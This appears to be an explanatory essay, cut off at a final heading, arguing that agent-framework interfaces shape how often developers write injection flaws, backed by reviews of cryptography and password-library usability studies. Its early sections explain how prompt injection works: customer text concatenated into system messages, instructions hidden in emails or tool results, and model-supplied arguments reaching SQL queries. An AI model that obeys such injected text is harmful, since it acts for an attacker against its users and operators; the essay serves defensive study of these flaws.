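# How the design of agent frameworks leads developers to write injection flaws

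## What an agent framework does with text

An agent framework is a software library that builds prompts, calls a language model and runs the tools named in the model's output. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the model's output is also text. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches a database or sends email. The framework describes the tool to the model and runs it with arguments taken from the model's output. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are well-known frameworks. Developers use them to build agents, which LangChain's documentation page *Agents* describes as language models that run tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

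Much of the text an agent handles comes from outside the developer's control. Untrusted input is any text an attacker could have written, including web pages, emails, retrieved documents, and model output derived from them. A program has an injection flaw if it lets untrusted input act as an instruction, a query or code. Web developers have known this problem from database queries for decades. Agents add a new interpreter, the language model, which accepts instructions in ordinary prose and has no grammar to separate them from the data it works on.

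How often developers write injection flaws may depend on the framework as well as on their own skill. The types its functions accept, its default settings, and the examples in its documentation could all matter.

### One request, step by step

Take a shop that uses an agent to answer customer email. Reduced to its core, and with small helper functions standing in for the framework's message types, the program looks like this in Python:

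```python
template = "Answer this customer email:\n{email}"
messages = [system("You work for a shop's support desk."),
            user(template.format(email=email))]

while True:
    reply = call_model(messages, tools=[find_orders])
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        break
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        args = json.loads(call.arguments)
        messages.append(tool_result(call.id, find_orders(**args)))
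```

The first line defines a prompt template, which is fixed text with slots that the program fills when it runs. The `format` call copies the email into the slot. The result is a single string, and the program no longer has a record of which characters came from the developer and which from the customer.

Each message then gets a chat role, a label that identifies its source. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing directions), user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool. These labels are a weak security boundary. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that a language model works on one linear sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and has no built-in handling of roles. Software inserts special tokens to mark where each message begins and whose it is, and the model learns in training to take notice of them. A parameterised query, by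 contrast, sends its values to the database separately from the query text, so no value can change what the query means.

Along with the messages, the program sends a description of each tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the usual form as a name, a prose explanation, and a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's service inserts these descriptions into the system message, so a description that a third party wrote ends up beside the developer's directions.

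The model replies with text or with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments in JSON. The application parses the arguments, runs the function and sends the result back as a string, in any format the developer chooses. The model then produces its next reply. A framework automates this loop. In LangChain's *create_agent*, the developer passes a model name, a list of Python functions and a system prompt, which can be a plain string, and the library repeats the loop until a reply contains no tool calls. This saves a lot of work, but the developer may never look at the code that passes text from one step to the next.

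### Where injection happens

Untrusted text enters the prompt in two lines of the program above: the line that fills the template and the line that appends the tool's result, since an order record may hold a delivery note that the customer typed. A small change makes matters worse:

```python
messages = [system("You work for a shop's support desk. "
                   "The customer's notes: " + notes)]
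```

The customer's notes now carry the system role. Python raises no objection, because both pieces are strings.

Prompt injection is untrusted input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the developer's. The name comes from an analogy with SQL injection, the equivalent attack on database queries (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). Writers often call it direct when the attacker is the person typing to the agent, and indirect when the instruction is in a web page, document or tool result that the agent reads.

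MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers prompts that a program builds from outside data in this way. In its first example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue entries and pastes the user's two identifiers into the question. The suggested fix is to check that each identifier consists of a fixed prefix and some digits. This works well because such a string can't contain an instruction, but no such check is possible for an email. The other example is a LangChain agent with a secret in its system prompt, and the suggested fix is to add an instruction telling the model to refuse requests for the secret. MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated" by this, which seems generous because the fix depends on the model obeying one sentence over another. The entry's last suggestion, to keep secrets out of the prompt,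 is sounder.

Production software has the flaw too. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a vulnerability that GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, disclosed in October 2026. A logged-in user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and potentially cause commands to run under other users' names. According to the record, the fault lay in how the product assembled the conversation it sent to the model.

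Injection can also happen at the other end of the loop, where model output enters a sink. A sink is a function that interprets its argument, such as a database call, a shell command or Python's `eval`, which runs a string as code. Suppose the shop's developer wrote the search tool like this:

```python
def find_orders(city):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = '" + city + "'")
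```

The model supplies `city`. A quotation mark inside the value ends the quoted text early, and the database reads whatever follows as part of the query. Anyone whose email can influence the model's choice of `city` can therefore influence the query. OpenAI recommends a strict mode that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema, but that helps little here because the schema requires only a string, and a value containing injected SQL meets that requirement.

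MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry on unvalidated model output, compares many such cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker's text is stored harmlessly and a program later copies it into a query. Developers tend to be less careful with data from their own database, and they can easily make the same mistake with a value from their own model. The fix is also the same, since a parameterised query protects this tool whatever the model produces.

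Some writers use "sink" more broadly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies it to any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, including following a link or sending information to a third party. This broader usage is useful because it covers harms that don't depend on a tool interpreting text, such as when an email tool leaks a customer's address. The narrower usage covers cases where a well-designed function could have refused the input or made it harmless, which are the cases where interface design can help most.

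### Three kinds of fault

News reports and vulnerability records tend to use "prompt injection" for three different faults, which have different owners.

A framework bug is a defect in the library's own code. The developer followed the documentation, but the library did not behave as documented. A new release of the library fixes the bug without any change to the application.

A developer-written flaw is in the application, as with the shop's concatenated system message and its search tool. The framework accepted a string and passed it on, as documented. Often the documentation even warns against writing such code. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, OpenAI advises Agent Builder users to keep untrusted variables out of developer messages, which carry the developer's instructions. Such advice protects an application only if the developer remembers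 to follow it.

A model failure can occur even when the library and the application are both correctly written. The developer can put the email in a user message, label it as customer text and use parameterised queries throughout, and the model can still follow an instruction in the email. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* calls robustness against such attacks a "hard, open problem", and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that defences inside the model, such as training it to reject malicious input, provide no guarantees. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes language models as "inherently confusable" and the danger as a residual risk that no product can remove.

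Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the problem has no complete solution, even in principle, because whether an agent should act on a piece of text depends on the circumstances. A customer's email asking the shop to change a delivery address contains an instruction, and the agent may be right to carry it out. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules in response will block actions that really are legitimate. If they are right, separating data from instructions will never fully protect the model. Their argument does not apply to sinks, however, because a parameterised query still prevents SQL injection when the attacker has completely fooled the model.

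A single incident can involve more than one of these faults. For example, an email may mislead the model (a model failure), which then passes an argument that alters a database query (a developer-written flaw). The line between a framework bug and a developer-written flaw can also shift over time. LangChain lets developers write prompt templates in jinja2, a template language in which a hostile template may run arbitrary Python code. Since version 0.0.329, LangChain has run these templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment, by default, according to its reference page *string*. The page describes the sandbox as a best effort and still tells developers not to accept jinja2 templates from untrusted sources.

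Official categories blur the distinction further. MITRE defines CWE-1427 as constructing prompts in a way that causes the model to confuse user input with the developer's directives, so one weakness covers both the application's prompt construction and the model's confusion. But MITRE acknowledges in the same entry that a model often cannot tell malicious prompt text from the rest, however the developer arranged the prompt.

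*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides an agent into the model, the system-level controls around it, the harness that manages prompts and execution, and the tools. According to the paper, failures in the model and the harness are hard to predict, while conventional controls with fixed rules suit the tools and the environment they run in. An agent framework supplies most of the harness and determines how developers define tools, so it has some influence on both groups of components.

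### What would show that the interface matters

The claim under test is that the design of a framework's interface predicts how often developers write injection flaws into their own programs. If the claim is true, then among similar developers given the same task and model, those whose framework accepts any string in a system prompt will write flawed programs more often than those whose framework requires some proof of where the string came from. The rival explanation is that flaws come from inexperience, haste or ignorance of the risk, in which case a new interface would change little. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) finds that current agents do not isolate trusted from untrusted data, but because this finding is about agents in general, it does not show which explanation is correct.

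To test whether an interface leads developers to write flaws, researchers can randomly assign developers to one of two interfaces, set them the same task, and check the finished code against a fixed list of flaws. Random assignment spreads skill and experience evenly across the groups if the groups are large enough. A small cryptography study illustrates this kind of comparison and its pitfalls. In *FluentCrypto*, Kafader and Ghafari (2021) gave eight software professionals three tasks to solve with the standard cryptographic library of Node.js (a system for running JavaScript on servers) and with a simpler interface the researchers had designed. Every participant wrote secure solutions with the new interface. However, eight people is very few, the researchers were testing their own product, and because participants used both libraries, practice with one may have helped them with the other.

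In a before-and-after comparison, researchers count the flaws in real applications written before and after a framework changed a default. Models, documentation and public awareness change over the same months, so a second framework that kept its old default would help to separate the causes. Researchers also need to distinguish how often developers write a flaw from how much harm it can do. LangChain's jinja2 sandbox, for example, may have made hostile templates less dangerous without making developers any less likely to accept them.

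Counts of published vulnerabilities are the easiest evidence to gather and the weakest. They depend on how many people use a framework, how many researchers search it for flaws, and how analysts classify the flaws. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in November 2026, but that figure is not an estimate of how common the flaw is, because MITRE's guidance in CWE-1426 assigns most prompt injection cases to the older category of command injection, and cases where model output reaches a code interpreter to code injection.

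### Green and Smith's principles

Comparing interfaces requires some standard of what a good one looks like. The best-known standard for security libraries dates from 2016, when Green and Smith, in *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, objected to a habit among designers of cryptographic libraries: treating the programmers who use them as experts who ought to know better. Many security incidents, they observed, came from developers' mistakes with interfaces that demanded specialist knowledge. They proposed ten principles, here in paraphrase:

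1. Build security functions into ordinary interfaces, so that most developers never handle them directly.
2. Make the interface powerful enough for both security and other requirements.
3. Make it easy to learn without expertise in cryptography.
4. Fit the way developers already work.
5. Make it easy to use without documentation.
6. Make it hard to misuse, and let incorrect use cause visible errors.
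7. Choose defaults that are safe and never ambiguous.
8. Offer a testing mode with reduced security.
9. Keep code that uses the interface easy to read and maintain.
10. Help with, or take over, the messages that end users see.

Principles 5, 6 and 7 are the most relevant to agent frameworks, and the ordinary prompt template does badly on them. In discussing use without documentation, Green and Smith warn about interfaces that look self-explanatory but are not. A template slot fits that description, because anyone can fill it with a string, but it treats a company name and a stranger's email alike. Incorrect use also causes no visible error. In cryptography, a key of the wrong length will often stop the program. By contrast, the shop's agent still answers honest customers well with their notes in the system message, so ordinary testing will not expose the flaw.

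Developers who never think about a protection get the framework's default. A protection is a safe default if it applies unless the developer explicitly turns it off, and opt-in if it applies only when the developer asks for it. LangChain's `create_agent` has a setting that pauses the agent before a chosen step, which the documentation recommends for adding a user's confirmation. This setting is empty by default, so confirmation before a tool runs is opt-in.

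The principles have less evidence behind them than their reputation suggests. *Don't forget your classics* (Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) collected 883 recommendations on interface design and secure engineering from 65 papers spanning 45 years, and found that researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of them empirically. They had tested an even smaller share of the recommendations specific to security interfaces.

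At least one serious study has tested Green and Smith's list of ten principles. In *Usability Smells*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019) gathered 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven cryptographic libraries and sorted the 2,317 relevant ones into 16 recurring problems. Many of the problems matched a breach of one of the principles, and some matched none. This is reasonable evidence that developers get stuck where a library ignores the principles. It is weaker evidence about security, because people post questions when their code fails, and a prompt template that puts a stranger's text in the system message still runs. For injection flaws, the principles are best treated as hypotheses until someone compares the code developers write using frameworks that follow them with the code they write using frameworks that don't.

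## Experiments with cryptographic and password libraries

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind on encryption and password-storage libraries. Misused encryption, like an injection flaw, often leaves a program working normally, so these experiments give some idea of how much an interface can help developers who get no sign that anything is wrong.

### Five Python libraries

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues studied code from 256 Python programmers, who each used one of five cryptographic libraries. They emailed about 52,000 people who contributed to Python projects on GitHub, without offering payment or mentioning security. Of the 1,571 who agreed to take part, 256 finished with usable results. About three quarters of these programmed as part of their main job, and about the same share had no background in security.

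The researchers assigned the five libraries at random. PyCrypto was the most popular, and M2Crypto gives Python programs access to OpenSSL, an old and widely used library. PyCrypto and M2Crypto both let the programmer choose the algorithm and settings. The designers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl wanted to make encryption easier and built most of those choices into their libraries.

Some participants worked on symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. They had to generate a key, store it in a password-protected file, and use it on a short text. The others worked on asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. They had equivalent tasks and also had to check a certificate (a signed file that identifies the owner of a public key). All participants read that the code was for volunteers who record pollution and human trafficking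 in dangerous places, and that the volunteers' devices might be seized, so they had good reason to think about security.

Two reviewers judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. A solution with even one security error counted as insecure. The table compares the libraries on the symmetric tasks. Its last two columns are odds ratios, calculated by dividing the ratio of successes to failures with each library by the same ratio for PyCrypto. The usability score comes from a standard questionnaire on which an average product gets 68 out of 100.

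| Library | Designed for ease of use | Usability score | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | no | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | no | 34 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | yes | 67 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| Keyczar | yes | 41 | 0.10 | 24.5 |
| PyNaCl | yes | 67 | 1.6 | 11.3 |

Developers wrote far more secure code with all three libraries designed for ease of use than with PyCrypto. M2Crypto's small advantage could be due to chance, as could the slightly higher odds of working code with cryptography.io and PyNaCl. On the symmetric tasks, 89.5% of solutions worked with cryptography.io and 87.9% with PyNaCl. The lowest rate was 13.7%, for Keyczar on the asymmetric tasks.

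Keyczar's results show that a security rate can mislead when it counts only working solutions. Its 37 participants were given 91 tasks in total and produced 23 working solutions, of which 18 were secure. Most of the working solutions were therefore secure, but only about one task in five resulted in code that was both working and secure. Keyczar's documentation was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples, and it did not describe how to generate a key from within a program. Acar and colleagues point out that a developer who gives up on Keyczar might turn to PyCrypto, whose users liked it better but wrote code that was much less secure.

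### Fewer choices and missing features

The researchers also counted particular errors. The next table gives their counts for the symmetric tasks, with the number of participants in each group.

| Library (participants) | Weak algorithm | Weak mode | Fixed starting value | Key stored unencrypted | Home-made key derivation | Fixed salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto (41) | 17 | 23 | 29 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
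| M2Crypto (20) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cryptography.io (39) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Keyczar (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PyNaCl (29) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 1 |

The first three error columns concern encrypting the text. A programmer using PyCrypto has to pick an algorithm, a mode (the rule for handling text longer than one block) and a starting value, which should differ for every message. PyCrypto's default mode and default starting value are insecure, and its documentation did not warn against either. Programmers using the three simpler libraries did not have to make these choices, and none of them made any of these errors.

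The last three columns concern key storage, where the simpler libraries did much worse. To protect a key with a password, a program must first turn the password into a second key. This calculation should be deliberately slow and include a salt, a random value that makes the result differ even for identical passwords. PyNaCl had no function for this, and 17 solutions contained an improvised one, often a single calculation that an attacker could repeat very quickly. The cryptography.io library had a suitable function, with an example that used a random salt, but the documentation did not explain why the salt had to be random, and ten solutions used a fixed salt.

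Developers who use an encryption library have to store keys, though the library's designer may see this as a side issue. *Dazed and Confused* (Hazhirpasand, Nierstrasz and Ghafari, 2021) sorted 500 Stack Overflow posts about 20 cryptographic libraries by their main problem. Of these, 45 were about generating or storing keys and only two were about attacks.

The results for checking certificates were even worse. PyCrypto could not check them, and Keyczar and PyNaCl supported the task only indirectly. Across all five libraries, 22.4% of participants with this task wrote working code, and none of their solutions was secure.

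Example code also explains a difference between M2Crypto and PyCrypto that their interfaces cannot. Both libraries let the programmer choose a weak algorithm, but no M2Crypto user did. The first search results for encryption with M2Crypto contained code using AES, a sound modern algorithm, while those for PyCrypto used DES, an obsolete one. When storing the key, 11 PyCrypto users chose DES, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code.

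The participants often failed to notice their mistakes. Each had two or three tasks, and for 78 of the 396 solutions (about 20%), the participant agreed that the code was secure but the reviewers found it insecure. The researchers found no library that significantly reduced this false confidence. A simpler interface reduced the number of errors, but there is no good evidence that it helped people recognise the errors they still made.

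### A helper that developers had to ask for

Everyone in that experiment knew the task was about encryption, but developers who build a registration form or an email agent may not be thinking about security at all. A second line of research looked at what a library does for such developers.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students in Bonn a working day to complete the registration page of a social network. The page had to save each new user's password. A secure program saves a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse. The program also uses a salt and many repetitions of the calculation to slow down password guessing by anyone who steals the database.

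Half the students used Spring, a Java framework with a password helper that supplies the salt and the repetitions automatically. The other half used JSF, a Java framework without such a helper. Within each half, five students had instructions to store the passwords securely. The other five believed that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, and their instructions did not mention security.

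The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 and counted 6 points, which corresponded to good industry practice, as secure.

| | Spring, with helper | JSF, without helper |
|---|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 3 of 5 secure | 1 of 5 secure |
| Not told | 0 of 5 secure | 0 of 5 secure |

The ten students who were not told all scored zero. None of them so much as hashed the passwords, with or without a helper.

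Lack of knowledge does not explain this, since all five Spring users in the group that had no security instruction showed a good understanding of hashing in interviews afterwards. Eight of the ten students in that group said that the task had not asked for security, or that they had not realised it was required. One of them could not say whether Spring supported secure storage, "because I didn't look for it". In the other group, a student who could explain neither hashing nor salting scored 6 points by calling Spring's helper, although his registration page did not work.

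Spring's helper was opt-in. It worked well when developers called it, but nothing in the usual steps for saving a user's details prompted them to do so. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework that stored passwords securely by default and found none. They suspect this is because a password reaches the framework as a string, which the framework cannot easily distinguish from a name or a postal address.

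An agent framework likewise cannot apply a protection only to the shop's customer notes until the developer specifies which text is customer notes and which is standing directions.

Professional teams have shown a similar pattern. An analysis by Finifter and Wagner partly motivated the work of Naiakshina and colleagues. It covered web applications that nine professional teams had built in a 30-hour contest. Protections that the frameworks applied automatically were effective against several kinds of flaw. Many of the frameworks also supported secure password storage, but the teams did not use it. This comparison is useful because the developers and the time pressure were the same for the automatic protections and the optional ones.

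### Larger groups and paid work

Groups of five were too small for precise measurement, so the researchers extended the study to 40 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that 14 of the 20 students who received the security instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. Those two gave up, so nobody without the instruction submitted secure storage. Twelve of the 20 with the instruction achieved some level of security. Among those twelve, using Spring clearly improved quality. All but one of the Spring users scored 6 points, while JSF users scored from 2 to 6.

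Of the 28 students whose solutions were not secure, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up whose developer had just left. They hired 43 freelancers to write the registration code, for €100 or €200, and revealed their purpose only after the work was complete. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study from the statistics.

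Of the 21 freelancers instructed to store passwords securely, 13 did so to some degree in their first submissions, compared with 4 of the 21 without the instruction. This standard was low, since 5 of the 13 had only applied MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. Only 5 of the 21 with the instruction and 2 of the 21 without it reached the 6 points that counted as secure in the first student study.

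Many of the freelancers could have added some protection quickly. The researchers asked 18 people who had delivered plain-text storage to fix it, and they took a median of about three hours. One called the job "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, but he added only unsalted MD5. Several others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Doubling the fee had no significant effect on security, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

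The study confirms that paid developers often leave out security when nobody asks for it. It can't show whether a helper would have changed that, because the researchers had dropped the Spring condition and all the freelancers worked with JSF.

### Whether skill removes the effect

The evidence that flaws come mainly from inexperience is mixed and mostly weak. In the Python experiment, Acar and colleagues found that years of Python programming did not help predict whether code worked or was secure. Participants with a security background had about 1.6 times the odds of writing secure code, but the difference was not statistically significant. Java experience did not predict the freelancers' scores either. However, Naiakshina and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 307 GitHub users in which programming experience had a significant effect on security.

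Evidence from a much larger body of code is consistent with the null results. For *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019) examined 2,324 open-source Java projects that used Java's standard cryptographic library. A program called CogniCrypt checked the code against rules for correct use, and 1,682 of the projects (72%) broke at least one.

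The researchers then traced each use of the library to the developer who had last changed it. They measured experience by the number of changes a developer had made to cryptographic code, the variety of functions used, the number of projects, and the number of days on which they had contributed. More active developers wrote more secure code and more insecure code, but the secure share did not rise. Only the least active group stood out, which the researchers attribute to small numbers, because the code of a developer with only two changes can easily be all secure or all insecure.

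Results varied far more between parts of the library than between levels of experience. Developers used the class for generating random numbers correctly almost every time, but for five other classes, including the main one for encryption, at most 6.6% of uses were correct. Interface design may not be the only reason for this difference, because some of these classes also do harder jobs and CogniCrypt may apply stricter rules to them. The measure of experience is also crude, since someone can write a lot of cryptographic code without learning that it is wrong, especially if it works.

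A small experiment with Rust, a systems programming language, gives a reason not to trust a designer's intentions. *How Usable are Rust Cryptography APIs?* (Mindermann, Keck and Wagner, 2018) compared ring, whose developer wanted it to be foolproof, with rust-crypto, whose developer put power ahead of convenience. Students who had just completed a Rust course had 90 minutes to add symmetric encryption to a program. The researchers excluded six who had tried to write their own cipher, leaving 11 in each group.

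The researchers expected ring users to do better, but four rust-crypto users finished and no ring user did. All four had used a code example from rust-crypto's repository that happened to fit the task, and the rust-crypto users who didn't use it did about as badly as the ring group. Many ring users lost their time on a single function that overwrote its input with its output and required them to reserve extra space at the end of the input.

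The rust-crypto group also had more experience with Rust, which may account for part of its lead. With 11 people per group, the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of the example. The observations about security are more informative. In screen recordings and later conversations, no participant worried about the security of their choices, and all of them accepted the library's defaults. As a result, every rust-crypto user got encryption that does not detect tampering. If the ring users had finished, their programs would have been safer, because ring offered no such option.

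### How much belongs to the interface

Acar and colleagues assigned libraries at random, so they can say that the choice of library affected security. One limitation is that people dropped out at different rates. Of the 136 who agreed to do the symmetric tasks with Keyczar, only 26 reached the final survey, and those who persisted may have been unusually able. The comparison between PyCrypto and cryptography.io is more trustworthy because 48 of 136 people in each group reached the survey. Similar shares of their solutions worked, but the odds that a solution was secure differed by a factor of about 19.

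The other complication is that each library came as a package. Its functions, defaults, documentation and the examples on other people's websites all differed at once. Some of the results nevertheless allow a partial separation:

- The simpler libraries gave users no opportunity to choose a weak algorithm or mode for encrypting text. The absence of those errors follows directly from the interface, however good or bad the documentation was.
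- The cryptography.io library has a simple layer, which was sufficient for most of the symmetric work, and a low-level layer, which the asymmetric tasks required. Its advantage over PyCrypto shrank from an odds ratio of about 19 on the symmetric tasks to about 1.5 on the asymmetric ones. The tasks differed as well as the layers, but this is what one would expect if the simple layer had produced the gain.
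- The contrast between M2Crypto and PyCrypto in the choice of algorithm has to come from something other than the interface, since both allowed the same mistake. Examples found by searching are the likely cause.

Experiments that alter one library better isolate the effect of its interface. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary PyCrypto with a version modified to show a warning and advice when a programmer used it insecurely. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of the participants who saw the advice improved their code. This is good evidence that feedback from a library can change what developers write, at least when the library can recognise the mistake.

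In the small Node.js study by Kafader and Ghafari, the new interface was a layer on top of the standard library, so the underlying encryption was the same. On the two harder tasks, three of the ten solutions participants completed with the standard interface were secure, compared with all 15 completed with the new one. A common fault with the standard interface was a key derived from a password written into the program. The new interface generated a key by default, and nobody using it wrote one into the program. However, its documentation and error messages were also new, so even in this comparison the functions were not the only difference.

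The samples and tasks further limit these findings. Only about half a percent of those invited to the Python study volunteered, and the participants in the first two password studies and the Rust experiment were students. Laboratory tasks lasted from minutes to a day, and participants had no colleague to review their code and no later chance to repair it. These conditions probably distort absolute error rates more than the differences between libraries, since they applied to every group.

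The firmest result for agent frameworks is that developers who are not thinking about security will leave an opt-in protection unused. The evidence for safe defaults is less direct, because none of the password experiments tested a framework with protection on by default. That evidence comes from encryption, where a library can choose a sound algorithm without any information about the text it will encrypt. A prompt library can't protect against untrusted input in the same way without information about which text is untrusted, so password storage is the closer comparison.

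PyNaCl's users wrote sound encryption when the library covered the task, but improvised badly when it did not. Similarly, if an agent framework keeps instructions and data apart but has no way to insert, say, a retrieved document, developers might go back to joining strings by hand.

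## Documentation, code examples and coding assistants

Many developers look for other people's code when they can't find a suitable function in a library, and many do so even when the library has exactly what they need. The examples they find can make their programs safer or less safe without any change to the library.

### The same tasks with four sources of help

In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) gave Android developers identical programming tasks but different sources of help. The work, later described in a magazine article (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), began with a survey of 295 people who had apps in Google's store. Most of those who had looked up encryption or secure connections treated them like any other programming problem, and many used search engines and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Of those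 who had looked up Android's permission system, however, 41% used the official documentation and 29% used Stack Overflow, perhaps because permissions are specific to Android. Developers with questions about a particular agent framework may turn to its official documentation for the same reason.

The experiment had 54 participants, recruited around Washington, DC and in two German university towns. Most were students, and eight worked as Android programmers. The researchers assigned them in rotation to four groups. One group could use only Android's official documentation, one only Stack Overflow, and one only two books, while the last could use anything. Everyone received a partly built app that recorded how long its user spent in different places. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks:

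- connect to a server securely, although its certificate carried the wrong name
- let other apps by the same developer use one of this app's services
- save the user's login details on the phone
- make a button dial the customer support number

Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. The insecure solutions included choices such as saving the login details where every other app could read them, or making the button work by requesting a permission it did not need. The instructions did not mention security. The researchers had checked beforehand that each source contained a secure answer to every task.

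Participants solved 67% of their tasks with Stack Overflow and 66% with books, but only 40% with the official documentation. The order changed when the researchers checked the working solutions for security.

| Source of help | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 85.7% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73.0% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 65.5% |
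| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51.4% |

Developers who used the documentation and those who used books each wrote a significantly higher share of secure code than those who used Stack Overflow. The difference between developers who could choose their sources freely and those who used Stack Overflow could be due to chance.

As with Keyczar, a percentage based only on working solutions makes a source that left many people stuck look better than it was. The documentation group (13 people) and the Stack Overflow group (14 people) each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. Stack Overflow users also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, compared with three from the documentation group, whose other attempts mostly failed.

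A failed attempt in a laboratory harms nobody, but a developer who has to finish a product will look for help elsewhere, as the free-choice group did. They started every attempt with a Google search, and all of them opened the official documentation at some point. They viewed more pages of documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as time ran out they often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet, and their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group.

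Acar and colleagues also recorded participants thinking aloud as they worked. Participants who had only documentation or books could often explain the secure solution correctly but not write it. One had almost finished but said, "I don't know where to put the permission". Some participants who used Stack Overflow had working code but no explanation of it, and others pasted code they knew to be unsafe. In 79% of all tasks, the participant never mentioned security. The 14 participants with recent professional experience solved more tasks than the others, but about the same share of their solutions was secure.

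Each group had only 13 or 14 people, and many participants were students, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The results for books are still encouraging, because they suggest that the same resource can help developers write code that both works and is secure. However, only one free-choice participant consulted a book.

### From Stack Overflow into apps

The participants visited 41 Stack Overflow threads relevant to their tasks. Twenty contained ready-to-paste code, and in ten of these all of the code was insecure. Some of it suppressed certificate errors by accepting every certificate. Only three of those ten threads discussed the danger. Threads with code were also more popular than threads without it.

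Insecure snippets reach real software. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) summarises earlier research in which 30% of the cryptographic examples on Stack Overflow were insecure, and more than 190,000 Android apps contained code from those insecure examples. Among apps on Google Play that reused code from the site, 97% had reused at least one insecure example. Another study found that insecure posts tended to have more views and higher scores than secure ones. Stack Overflow has published advice on avoiding the eight most common errors that researchers found in its snippets.

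These counts show that developers copy insecure code, but not that the examples caused the flaws, because the developers might have made the same mistakes unaided. Fischer and colleagues tested cause more directly. They first collected Google searches about encryption from 192 developers and found a 22.8% chance that at least one of the top three results led to insecure code. They then built a version of the search engine that ranked pages with secure examples higher and pages with insecure ones lower, and had 218 developers solve three programming tasks using either this version or the original.

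The more participants used the modified search, the more secure and working solutions they submitted. The researchers found no such effect among those who used ordinary Google. Nobody had told the participants that the study was about security, and both groups used the same programming interface. Only about a quarter of those who started the survey finished it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that the examples developers see first affect the code they write.

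### Secure examples as a remedy

One response to insecure examples is to publish good ones. *Usability and Security Effects of Code Examples on Crypto APIs* (Mindermann and Wagner, 2018) describes CryptoExamples, a website with short, complete programs for common cryptographic tasks. Experts review the examples, automatic tests check that they still work, and the licence lets anyone copy them without giving credit.

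They tested the site with 58 students who had to add encryption to a Java program. Half used Java's standard library and half used Keyczar. Within each half, some students started with the relevant CryptoExamples page open in a browser, and the others searched the web for examples. Students with the page were 73% more likely to complete the task and worked about twice as fast. A security scanner also issued 66% fewer warnings about their code. The gain in completion was larger for the standard library, at 184%.

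This is a large improvement for a remedy that leaves the library unchanged. However, the students had the right page from the start, so the experiment can't show whether developers would find it on their own, or what they would do when no example fits their task. A count of automatic warnings is also a rough measure of security.

Good code examples may work better than good explanations because many developers read little else. In *Zur Benutzbarkeit und Verwendung von API-Dokumentationen*, Huesmann, Zeier and colleagues (2020) tracked programmers' eye movements as they added encryption and digital signatures to a chat program. In the documentation the researchers had written for a library called eUCRITE, participants looked at code examples for an average of 494 seconds and at explanatory text for 16 seconds. Many never left the home page, and one complained of finding the tutorial only at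 the end.

With Tink, a cryptographic library from Google, the averages were 302 seconds for examples and 210 for text, so people do sometimes read explanations. The samples were small (12 and 13 people with usable recordings), and the two sets of documentation differed in many ways. Huesmann and colleagues list a sensible precaution from earlier research, which is to repeat critical information in a comment inside the example. Someone who copies the first example and leaves will not see a warning on a separate security page.

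### The first pages of agent frameworks

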